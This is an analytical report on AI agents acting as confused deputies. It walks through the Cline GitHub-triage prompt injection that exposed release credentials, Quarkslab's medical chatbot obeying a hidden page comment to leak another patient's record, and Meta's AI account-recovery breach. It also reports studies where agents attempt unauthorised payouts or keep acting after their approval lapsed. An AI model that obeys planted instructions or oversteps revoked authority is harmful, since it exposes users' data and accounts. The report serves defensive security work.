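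ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the example agent well but leaves out the failure to verify who was asking. The company's first response addressed both problems by replacing the shared secret and removing the agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built connections or agents with the same weaknesses, and advises them to require a second factor whenever an outside account is linked to a ServiceNow account.

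It also advises them to switch off agents they don't use. Costello found that any active agent could run, even one that nobody had made available in a chat channel. An administrator could therefore have wrongly believed that an agent was out of reach because employees had no way to talk to it. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a tool for overseeing agents, lists those unused for more than 90 days.

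## Repository agents that any GitHub user can trigger

Most of the agents described so far serve people with a login at the company that runs them. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, anyone with a free account can trigger some agents.

A GitHub project keeps its code in a repository, which usually has a list of issues where users report bugs. Popular projects get more issues than their maintainers can read, so some use an agent to label new reports, look for duplicates and perhaps reply. The maintainer sets this up with a workflow, a file in the repository that tells GitHub what to run when, for example, someone opens an issue. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, then runs the workflow's steps on a temporary machine. One step can be a ready-made component, called an action, that runs an agent such as Claude Code.

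The maintainer is the agent's creator, and the workflow file defines the agent. GitHub gives each run a token for the repository, and the file can narrow the token's permissions. The maintainer can also add stored secrets, such as the key for the model's paid API. The token and the secrets are the attached authority. The invoker is the stranger who opens the issue. That person could already read the public code and report bugs, so G \ U includes labelling issues, editing other people's issues, and using whatever the secrets give access to.

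As with Ruth's leave agent, the creator intends to lend out some of their permissions. A stranger can't label his own bug report, and the maintainer wants the agent to do it for him. But Ruth had to consider two different attackers, the employee who asks for too much and the outsider whose text reaches the agent through someone else. On GitHub, one person can be both, because posting the text also triggers the agent.

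### How Cline's release credentials came within reach

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue. *Clinejection*, by security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how they configured it. The Claude action normally runs only for people who can write to the repository, but the maintainers let anyone trigger it. The agent could run any shell command, and the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into its instructions.

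The workflow could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). It seemed that anyone who misled the agent could do little more than vandalise issues and steal the key for the model.

An attacker could reach the release credentials through a cache, where workflows save files, such as the software libraries a project needs, for reuse in later runs. At the time, every workflow on a project's main branch could write to the same cache, even if the workflow file never mentioned one. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded its libraries from that cache. Someone who could run commands in the triage workflow could therefore replace the saved libraries with altered ones. The altered code would then run during the next nightly release, on a machine that held the publishing credentials.

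Those credentials were meant for nightly test versions but also worked for production releases. On the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension, a token works for all of a publisher's extensions. On npm, a registry for JavaScript software, Cline published both nightly and production releases of its command-line tool under one package. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But an attacker with a token could publish without going through Cline's release process.

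The maintainers had limited the permissions listed in the workflow file, but the file didn't list the authority that mattered, which was to write to a cache that the release would later read. Tymshare's compiler had a similar problem, because its license for the statistics file covered a whole directory that also held the billing records.

### What the researcher showed and what the attacker did

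Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried several more times to reach the company, got no useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. He had tested the first step in a copy of the repository, using his own key for the model, and the agent ran his command every time. He didn't carry out the rest of the attack on Cline, though he had used the same cache technique in earlier disclosures.

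Someone else had probably gone further by then. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release workflow failed in an unusual way, and Khan recognised traces of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent reconstruction, claims that the attacker found Khan's public test and used it before he disclosed the flaw.

Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's post and began replacing its credentials. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. He forwarded the information to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. The management page that staff checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

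At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. It checked its other releases from the period and found no unauthorised versions of the editor extensions.

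The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Fewer developers may have been affected, since one person or automated system can download a package many times. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. In The Hacker News, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. But the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

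The token probably leaked through the triage agent. Cline's account gives this as the cause, and Khan calls it the most obvious path. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the token.

Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. When it replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one no longer works. It has also replaced its long-lived npm token with a system in which GitHub verifies the release workflow's identity each time the workflow publishes. An attacker who got code into that workflow could still publish during the run, but would have no token to use eight days later.

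### How common such workflows are

Cline could have known about the risk, because the security company Aikido had described the same pattern earlier that December and named it PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* covers workflows that give strangers' text to Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub's AI Inference. Aikido found that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. It doesn't name them or report how many projects it examined, so we can't tell how common the problem was among large companies.

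Daelman describes only one case in detail, Google's repository for Gemini CLI. Its triage agent had a token that could edit issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), along with keys for Gemini and Google Cloud. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, tested a private copy with dummy credentials. By planting an issue, it got the agent to write its credentials into the issue's text, which anyone could have read in the real repository. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Daelman reports no other vendor's response, though he writes that Aikido was working with more companies on fixes.

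Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their program traces whether an outsider's text can reach an agent or a model whose answer a later script acts on. It flagged 519 workflows, and the researchers read each one and judged 496 exploitable. They didn't attack the live projects, so some of these workflows may be harder to exploit in practice. Of the 187 previously unknown cases they prioritized for disclosure, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases when the researchers wrote the paper.

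Their counts differ greatly from one action to another:

| Action | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share | Built-in check on who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

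The built-in check can't explain the whole difference, because people use these tools for different jobs. AI Inference mainly returns text, which a later step might post as a comment or turn into a label, so many of its cases are probably less serious than Cline's. But when an action lacks a check, maintainers rarely add an effective one themselves. In 881 workflows, outsiders' text could reach a model or agent unless something blocked it. The action's built-in check blocked it in 335 of them, while maintainers had added an effective check in only 56.

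*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that an outsider could hijack 4,174 of 112,568 workflows collected in March 2026.

### Limiting who can start the agent

By default, the Claude action runs only for users with write access to the repository, so a stranger could not have started Cline's agent by opening an issue. Cline changed this setting because it wanted the agent to sort issues from people without write access. OpenAI's Codex repository also let any user start its issue-labelling agent, presumably for the same reason.

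A maintainer could instead review each new issue and start the agent by adding a label. This takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Its safety also depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the issue, because the agent still processes a stranger's text, as Ruth's agent does when Dana forwards a medical certificate in good faith.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but they still reach the model. Daelman reports that, once a workflow was open to everyone, Aikido could almost always get the Claude action to leak a privileged token, even when the agent had fetched the text itself. Having the agent fetch the issue text would therefore have been weak protection for Cline on its own.

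In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested how several controls affect both attacks and ordinary work. They ran agents that review pull requests in real workflows in temporary repositories, and tried nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks. All nine attacks worked without a defence. Restricting the agent to trusted authors stopped all nine, but it also made one of the five ordinary tasks fail, because the agent did not review outsiders' contributions.

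A stranger could also change part of the agent's definition. Coding agents look in the repository for a file of standing instructions from the repository's owner. When a workflow fetches a pull request for review, it also gets the contributor's version of that file, and the agent follows it as if the owner had written it. Letting a contributor replace the file is much like leaving a setuid program writable by everyone. In one test, such a file led Claude to overlook a security flaw that it reported when the file was absent. Two of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both attacks of this kind, but the workflow still presented the stranger's file to them as the owner's. Removing such files before the agent started cut successful attacks from nine to three.

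### Reducing what a run can reach

A read-only token is sensible, but it would have done little for Cline, whose token already couldn't change the code. It would have stopped an attacker from vandalising issues, but not from reaching the cache. Maintainers should also check where the token is stored. A standard step that copies the repository onto the machine also saves the token there, where an agent with a shell can find it. A one-line setting stops the token from being saved, and in tests by Isbarov and colleagues it blocked three of the nine attacks without affecting any ordinary task.

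Removing the agent's shell access would have stopped the attack on Cline at the first step, because every later step depended on running commands. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub commands. In the pull-request tests, five attacks still worked with the agent's tools restricted. Four of them only had to mislead the reviewer, and the fifth increased the model's usage bill.

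Isolating the cache would have protected the release even if the agent kept its shell. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that if people without write access can trigger a run, that run can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Opening an issue is such a trigger, so under this rule Cline's triage workflow couldn't have altered the libraries that the nightly release loaded. An attacker could still have run commands and stolen the model key. GitHub made the rule the default, which is important because a maintainer reading the workflow file would have seen no sign of the shared cache.

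Cline could have protected itself in January by building releases without the cache, which would have added a few minutes to each build. Khan also suggested publishing nightly versions under a separate identity. An attacker might then still have published a bad nightly version, but couldn't have used the nightly credentials to publish a production release.

### Letting the agent propose and another job write

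GitHub also offers a more thorough design, GitHub Agentic Workflows. The maintainer describes the task in ordinary language and sets limits, and GitHub's software turns the description into a multi-stage workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't.

The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, with read-only access to GitHub and a firewall that limits which sites it can contact. The agent holds no secrets, so a separate program keeps the model key and passes the agent's requests to the model. The agent can only propose changes to GitHub, such as adding a label. After it has finished, conventional software checks the proposals against a list of permitted operations, enforces a maximum number, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as links. A separate job with write permission then applies the remaining proposals.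 OpenSSH uses the same division between an exposed process and a privileged one.

For Cline, this separation would have limited the changes a misled agent could make to issues. It alone would not have protected the release credentials, because the attacker needed the agent to run commands on a machine that could write to the cache, not to change anything on GitHub. The container and the firewall would probably have stopped the attacker if they had kept those commands away from the cache.

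Some maintainers also warn the agent about planted instructions. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied 1,248 files written for GitHub's system and labelled the instructions in a sample of them. Only 9.4% addressed prompt injection. Such warnings are weak protection, and Wang and colleagues don't count them as a guard, so the low figure is less worrying than it sounds.

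The separate job can check whether a comment is allowed, but not whether a code review is misleading. When Isbarov and colleagues removed the agent's ability to merge code and let it only give advice, attacks on its judgement still produced misleading reviews.

Checking the agent's writes does not make it safe to let the agent read everything. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that the company Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The attack used a public issue to steer an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Posting a comment was presumably a permitted operation, so the writing job would not have blocked it. A maintainer can prevent this by letting an agent that answers strangers in public read only public content.

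## Customer support agents and Meta's account recovery failure

A customer who moves house can't edit a shop's account database, but she is entitled to have her own address changed in it. Traditionally, she phoned the shop, and a support worker who could edit every account changed hers. An agent that does this job needs much the same access, because any customer may contact it. In the earlier notation, G \ U contains every customer's record, and each customer is entitled to a tiny part of it.

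Many companies let signed-in customers change their address on a settings page, and an agent making that change could run with the customer's own permissions. Support teams mostly handle requests that customers can't complete on the settings page, such as a late refund or a lost password. For those requests, the agent has to use the company's authority, and something has to limit each customer to their own account.

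### A medical assistant that let the model choose the patient

The security company Quarkslab built a small application, FailMed AI, to show what happens without that limit. Patients sign in to a website, see some of their medical information, and can ask a chatbot to explain it. The chatbot runs on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. To fetch a medical history, the model gives a tool a patient number, and the tool returns the record with that number.

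The testers signed in as John Doe, patient 1. The model's instructions described the tool but set no limit on whose history it could fetch. When the testers asked for another patient's history, they got it. They then added a sentence telling the model it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed.

Next they sent the chatbot a web page about a supposed diabetes study. A hidden comment in the page's code instructed the model to retrieve patient 2's full history and print everything it had. The model complied even though the stricter instruction was still in place. Quarkslab concludes that a model is not a valid security boundary against such attacks, however good its instructions are.

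The experiment is weak evidence of how often models fail. Quarkslab doesn't report how many times it tried each request, and it tested only one old model, in an application it had designed to be vulnerable. A newer model might well ignore such a crude comment, although Quarkslab claims in a code note that any model could replace Haiku. The argument about the tool doesn't depend on the failure rate. The tool's code shows that it will return patient 2's record whenever the model requests it, so the stricter instruction only made the model less likely to do so.

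The testers also sent the file themselves and read the answer as John, so they demonstrated an attack by the invoker, not an outsider.

### Taking the identity from the session

Quarkslab offers two repairs, both in the tool's code. One compares the number from the model with the ID of the signed-in user and refuses if they differ. The other removes the number altogether. In pseudocode:

```
function get_my_history():
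    patient = session.user_id    # set by the server at sign-in
    return database.history_of(patient)
```

A session is the server's record that a particular browser has signed in. The browser sends a cookie with each message, and the server uses it to find the session before the model receives the message. The model can decide when to call the tool, but it cannot enter another patient's number. Ruth's own-row tool works the same way.

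The testers then restored the original instructions and sent the hidden comment again. This time the request failed. Because those instructions set no limit, the refusal must have come from the code.

Removing the number is safer where possible, because a programmer can get a comparison wrong. Quarkslab's published comparison uses a variable that the function never defines, probably because someone shortened the code for the article. That mistake would only make the tool fail, but a slightly different one could let every user pass the check.

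A doctor's version of the tool would still need the number, since she has many patients. The code would then have to check her ID against a list of the patients she treats. A parent asking about a child would need a similar entry. The hospital has to keep those lists where the conversation can't alter them.

As with Ruth's own-row tool, planted text can still expose the record of the user who gives it to the agent. If John uploads a stranger's page and the agent can send email, the session check won't protect John's history.

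### How strangers got reset links for Instagram accounts

People who have lost their passwords have no session. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using AI to help them because its support "hasn't always met expectations", as it acknowledged in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). In that December 2025 post, Meta announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook. It extended the assistant to Instagram on 19 March 2026 (Meta, 2026). By then, the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to add both actions on Instagram. Meta had also started offering it to people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, beginning with select cases in the United States and Canada.

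On 31 May, Meta discovered that outsiders were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Its fullest public explanation is *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. In the letter, Meta calls the tool High Touch Support but doesn't explain how it relates to the assistant the company announced in March. News reports treat the two as the same.

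A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. According to Meta, the system should have compared the address the user entered with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. A bug in "a separate code path" kept it from checking this properly, so it sent the link to the address entered even when the two didn't match. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

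The attackers' own account differs slightly. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iran hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker in the video uses a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, requests a password reset, and then asks the assistant in a chat to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code lets him reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduces the message to the assistant from one such video. It is a short, polite request that contains the target's username and the attacker's address, with no trick to make the model ignore its instructions.

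Meta did not respond when Krebs on Security asked about the video, so it hasn't confirmed that the attackers needed to fake their location or that the assistant could link a new email address to an account. If the assistant could do that, checking that a reset link goes to an address on the account would not be enough, because an attacker could link his own address first. Meta would also have to protect the linking step.

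### How many accounts, and for how long

Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people and dated it to 17 April, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). If that was the first misuse, the flaw went undetected for 44 days. Isaac and Tan (2026) instead write in the New York Times report *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that hackers discovered the bug in May.

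The number of accounts is also uncertain. Meta called its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the tool. SecurityWeek points out that the total of 20,225 may be too high for the same reason. Internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan give a figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Meta's filings in Maine and Nebraska don't mention the 34,000. Meta left accounts with two-factor authentication out of its public count, so the difference may be largely accounts where an attacker obtained a reset but couldn't log in.

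The stolen accounts included the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account and one belonging to a senior US Space Force official. The attackers posted political messages from both. They also took short user names, which people buy and sell, and claimed these were worth more than half a million dollars. Meta told the authorities it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had viewed, but they could have read the private messages in any account they entered.

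Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. Meta had a commercial reason to say so, because it was introducing customer service agents for other businesses at about the same time. But the explanation fits what the attackers showed. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would have sent the same links. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because it had Meta's authority to issue reset links but no reliable way to tell who was entitled to one.

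Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It also made the affected users prove their identity again before they could get back into their accounts. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes. The internal documents describe a narrower response: Meta left all its products on and paused one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". That experiment may be the disabled tool under another name.

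Stone said on Monday 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram groups claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which cites TechCrunch. Meta hasn't confirmed this, and some of those users may have lost their accounts before the fix and only noticed later.

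Meta could probably have found the flaw much sooner with a daily count of reset links sent to addresses that weren't on the account. Meta said the system should never have sent such a link, so even one was a reason to investigate.

### Proving who is asking without a session

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, a commentary on the case, suggests checking that the signed-in user owns the account before the tool acts. That check would work for FailMed AI, but it would make Meta's recovery tool useless, because people who can sign in rarely need to recover an account. When a visitor is locked out, the server has only her own claims about who she is.

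She therefore has to prove her identity through another channel, which the owner must have set up before the conversation began. The simplest is the mailbox already on the account:

```
function send_reset_link(account):
    address = database.email_on_file(account)
    send(address, new_reset_link(account))
```

Here the visitor may name any account, as on a forgotten-password form. If an impostor names the Obama White House, the link goes to whoever manages that account's email, so the impostor gets nothing even if the model treats the impostor's claims as true. As with the shorter repair to FailMed AI, the tool has no field for the dangerous value, so no programmer has to remember to check it. The company should still limit how many links the tool sends, because somebody could use it to flood an owner's inbox.

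In the hackers' video, the assistant sent the one-time code to an email address that the attacker had just supplied, so the code proved that he could read email at that address but did not prove his identity.

This design fails some of the people who most need support, those who have lost their old mailbox along with their password. The company then has to rely on weaker evidence. Meta mentions recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations, and an optional selfie video. A VPN can fake a location, which is presumably why the attacker in the video used one. A selfie is only useful if the company has a face to compare it with, and a business such as the cosmetics chain Sephora, which also lost its account, has no face to match. Selfies are also weak evidence for politicians, because an imitator can find hours of footage of them. A familiar device is better evidence, though a thief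 may have it.

Stricter checks also shut out more real owners. Meta told the New York Times that its automated agents had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in 2025. But Meta had already published a similar figure on the day it announced it was testing the assistant, so most of the improvement probably came from other changes. This makes it hard to tell how many owners would lose their accounts if Meta made the assistant more cautious.

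A waiting period can make up for weak evidence that the person making a request owns the account. When someone asks to replace the account's email address, the company could notify the old address and any device still signed in, then hold the change for several days. An owner who sees the notice can cancel the change. The delay is annoying for an owner who has really lost access to her old mailbox, and it offers little protection to a dormant account whose old mailbox nobody reads.

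Handing difficult cases to a person may help, and 404 Media reported that users who had lost their accounts could find no way to reach one. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also talk human support staff into giving them access, so staff also need evidence that the requester owns the account. Asking for confirmation in the chat would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

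Two-factor authentication protected accounts in this case because the tool could replace the password but apparently not the second factor. Meta wrote that a new password alone wasn't enough to log in to an account that had two-factor authentication, and the hackers said their method failed against such accounts. But people who lose their phones ask support to turn two-factor authentication off. If Meta let the same agent do this, one failed identity check could open those accounts too.

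## Experiments on whether agent frameworks check authority

Many developers build agents on a framework, a software library that passes the user's message to the model, reads the tool call in its reply and runs the tool. Since every call goes through the framework, the framework would be a natural place to check whether the person asking is entitled to the result. To find out whether frameworks make any such check, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents take payments and issue refunds.

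### Checking the tool and checking the call

Suppose a shop gives its support agent a tool for issuing refunds. Mellafe Zuvic calls this kind of permission capability gating. The shop still needs per-call authorization to decide whether a particular customer may have $900 refunded to an account it has never seen. Per-call authorization is a decision about one call with its actual values, made for the person in that session.

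LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools an agent can call, but by default none of them refuses a call because of the values in it. LangChain takes the tool's name from the model's reply, looks it up in a table, usually checks that the inputs have the right shape, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex works much the same way. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer restrict the agent to chosen actions and use a key with limited scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplied.

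Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability in any of the products. He tested no live service, he could not see what Stripe's hosted server checks, and the frameworks leave the decision to the developer. That is reasonable, because LangChain can't determine which accounts belong to a merchant or which employee is Dana. But the frameworks could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplies a rule for it, and instead they run it without one.

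### How often models attempt the call

The missing check matters mainly if models make such calls. To examine whether they do, Mellafe Zuvic draws on his own companion benchmark, in which the agent encounters a planted request for an unauthorised action, presented as a step in the user's task. The software around the model blocks any real effect, so the results count only attempts.

Across 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, which attempted it every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. Separate runs compared a crude demand with one disguised as part of the task. With the disguised demand, Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9% over 74 cases, and GLM-4.7's from 28.3% to 100% over 46.

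One person wrote all the attacks, each trial was a single turn, and the planted text always arrived by the same route. The averages for cheap and expensive models have no confidence intervals, though the difference is large enough that it probably isn't noise. An organisation shouldn't use these figures to estimate its own risk. They will also become outdated quickly, but the gap in the frameworks doesn't depend on which model a developer connects.

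### A list of permitted values

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It blocks calls to any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list. For listed tools, it checks protected values, such as a destination account, against a list of permitted ones. It then checks that a payment is a real number below a ceiling, and that any action that must not happen twice has a key for detecting repeats. If any error occurs, ScopeGate refuses the call.

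To test it, he fixed the model's output so that it always proposed changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. Under LangChain's normal handling, a mock payment system made the change. ScopeGate refused the same call because the operator's list held only the merchant's own account. The current version also stopped all 48 prepared evasions. One of them had beaten an earlier prototype, which let a payment pass if its amount was "not a number". He also gave an attacking model 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all.

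In a further test, the model Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten runs, again without success. These results follow largely from the design, since an account that isn't on the list can't pass. It is less clear how often ScopeGate would interfere with real work, because the only evidence is ten legitimate calls, all of which it allowed. If a merchant changed banks, the agent would refuse the new account until somebody verified it outside the conversation.

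Mellafe Zuvic writes that containment does not fix the underlying problem. The model is still misled, and ScopeGate governs only its tool calls, so the model can still put false or confidential text in its answer. That is a serious gap for an agent like Ruth's, which could do harm with one sentence about Bob's leave.

The published algorithm also doesn't check who is asking. If Ruth put ScopeGate in front of her lookup by employee number, the permitted list would need all 2,000 numbers for the agent to serve everyone. Dana could then ask for 418 and ScopeGate would allow it. Ruth could instead load a new list for each conversation, containing only the number of the employee who signed in. This fits Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that the policy come from outside the model and stay fixed during the conversation. But it is the same session check as the one from Quarkslab's medical assistant, and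 ScopeGate would only be a convenient place to put it.

### A token for each call

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and removes the agent's standing authority. For every call, the model must declare an intent from a fixed list. A separate program then checks the call against a policy the developer wrote. If the call passes, the program issues a capability token, a short-lived credential for that action on that resource. The tool won't run without this token. The idea comes from the capabilities that Hardy came to prefer.

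Suppose Ruth protects her lookup by employee number this way. Dana's number is 417 and Bob's is 418. The table shows three calls, and a line that a stranger planted in a medical certificate prompts the last one.

| Check before the tool runs | Dana asks for 417 | Dana asks for 418 | Certificate asks for 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers reading leave balances | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The declared intent, "leave enquiry", is on the list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
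| The agent's trust score is high enough | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent has completed any required earlier steps | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent holds no conflicting permission, such as sending outside email | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The employee number comes from a trusted source | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The token is still valid and has calls left | Pass | Pass | No token |

The stranger fails because AgentCap tracks where protected values came from, and Ruth has labelled the text of certificates as untrusted. Dana succeeds with Bob's number because she typed it herself. In the benchmark tests, Suresh and Gao record the user's task as trusted context, which is sensible when the user's own money or mailbox is at stake. When an agent has attached authority, however, trusting the user's task lets through the person the check should stop.

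The other checks don't help, because the model chooses the intent, the trust score falls when the agent behaves oddly, and the earlier steps and conflicting permissions are part of the agent's history. The policy language has fields for the action, the resource and the tool, but none for the person who started the run. AgentCap ties delegated tokens to a session, which prevents an unrelated session from reusing them but doesn't determine what Dana may know. Ruth might solve this by having a trusted tool supply the number from the caller's sign-in and by not trusting numbers in the request, but that would recreate the own-row tool with more parts.

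AgentCap did well against attackers' instructions planted in tool results. Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks that include such attacks. They ran each model on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack | Points lost on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
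| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. InjecAgent has only 17 distinct user tasks, and the losses in its last column may amount to one or two tasks. The median time was 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to verify it, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

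AgentCap's policies matter more than its speed. Suresh and Gao wrote them by hand from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions and froze them before the runs. That was fair to the attacker, but few developers will have a complete description of what their users will ask. On AgentDojo, they compared AgentCap with Progent, where the model generates the policy at run time. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, and it often failed because its policies blocked legitimate values that nobody had anticipated. Hand-written policies can have mistakes too. AgentCap's analysis tool found that a customer service policy included an action for deleting customers that no sequence of steps could reach.

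The tokens' short lifetime added little protection. In a small controlled test, tokens limited only by lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before they expired, while the full set of checks blocked every malicious call. Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded because the policy had left a value unprotected or a source unlabelled. Others only required the model to write something in its answer, which a check on tool calls can't catch.

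### Permission that lapses before the agent acts

An agent can have permission when it starts a task and lose that permission before it finishes. Surapani and colleagues propose a test case in which a user gives an agent an hour of access to a database and cancels the task after 45 minutes, but the agent sends a query at minute 50. UNIX setuid scripts had a similar weakness, because the kernel checked one file and the interpreter could then open another.

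*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories, from three agent products, in which an agent did something that an approval did not cover. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and an attacker could rewrite it before it ran. In the other twelve, the product went beyond what the user had approved even if nothing changed afterward, as when Cursor displayed a command without its arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that such flaws occur in real products but not how common they are across the industry.

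He then ran five models on 18 tasks with local services. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the service's owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

| Model | Agent got no signal | Agent got a notice | Agent could query the status |
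|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused the remaining runs as possible cyber misuse.)

Without a signal, even a diligent agent would have failed in 22 of the 36 changes, because its ordinary tools could not reveal that anything had happened. Three of the models nearly always stopped when they got a notice. When the agents were given only a way to check, GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Whether a creator can rely on an agent to check that it still has permission therefore depends on the model.

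The paper's first version reported a starker main result, that agents went ahead in 207 of 216 runs after their authority had lapsed. The revised version clarifies that the model in those runs was Qwen, a small model, which committed the change even though its input flagged the problem. The other four models rarely did so, though GPT-5.6 Sol also refused all 54 harmless versions of the tasks.

Human approval isn't enough by itself, because it can be out of date by the time the call runs. LangChain has an optional component that pauses the agent until a person approves a call, then runs the call without checking again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during the pause, and LangChain carried out all 28 writes it had presented for approval. This can also happen without any outside change. Each of the five models sometimes bundled two edits to the same ticket, both approved for the same version.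 The first edit created a new version, which made the second approval out of date, but LangChain ran the second edit anyway.

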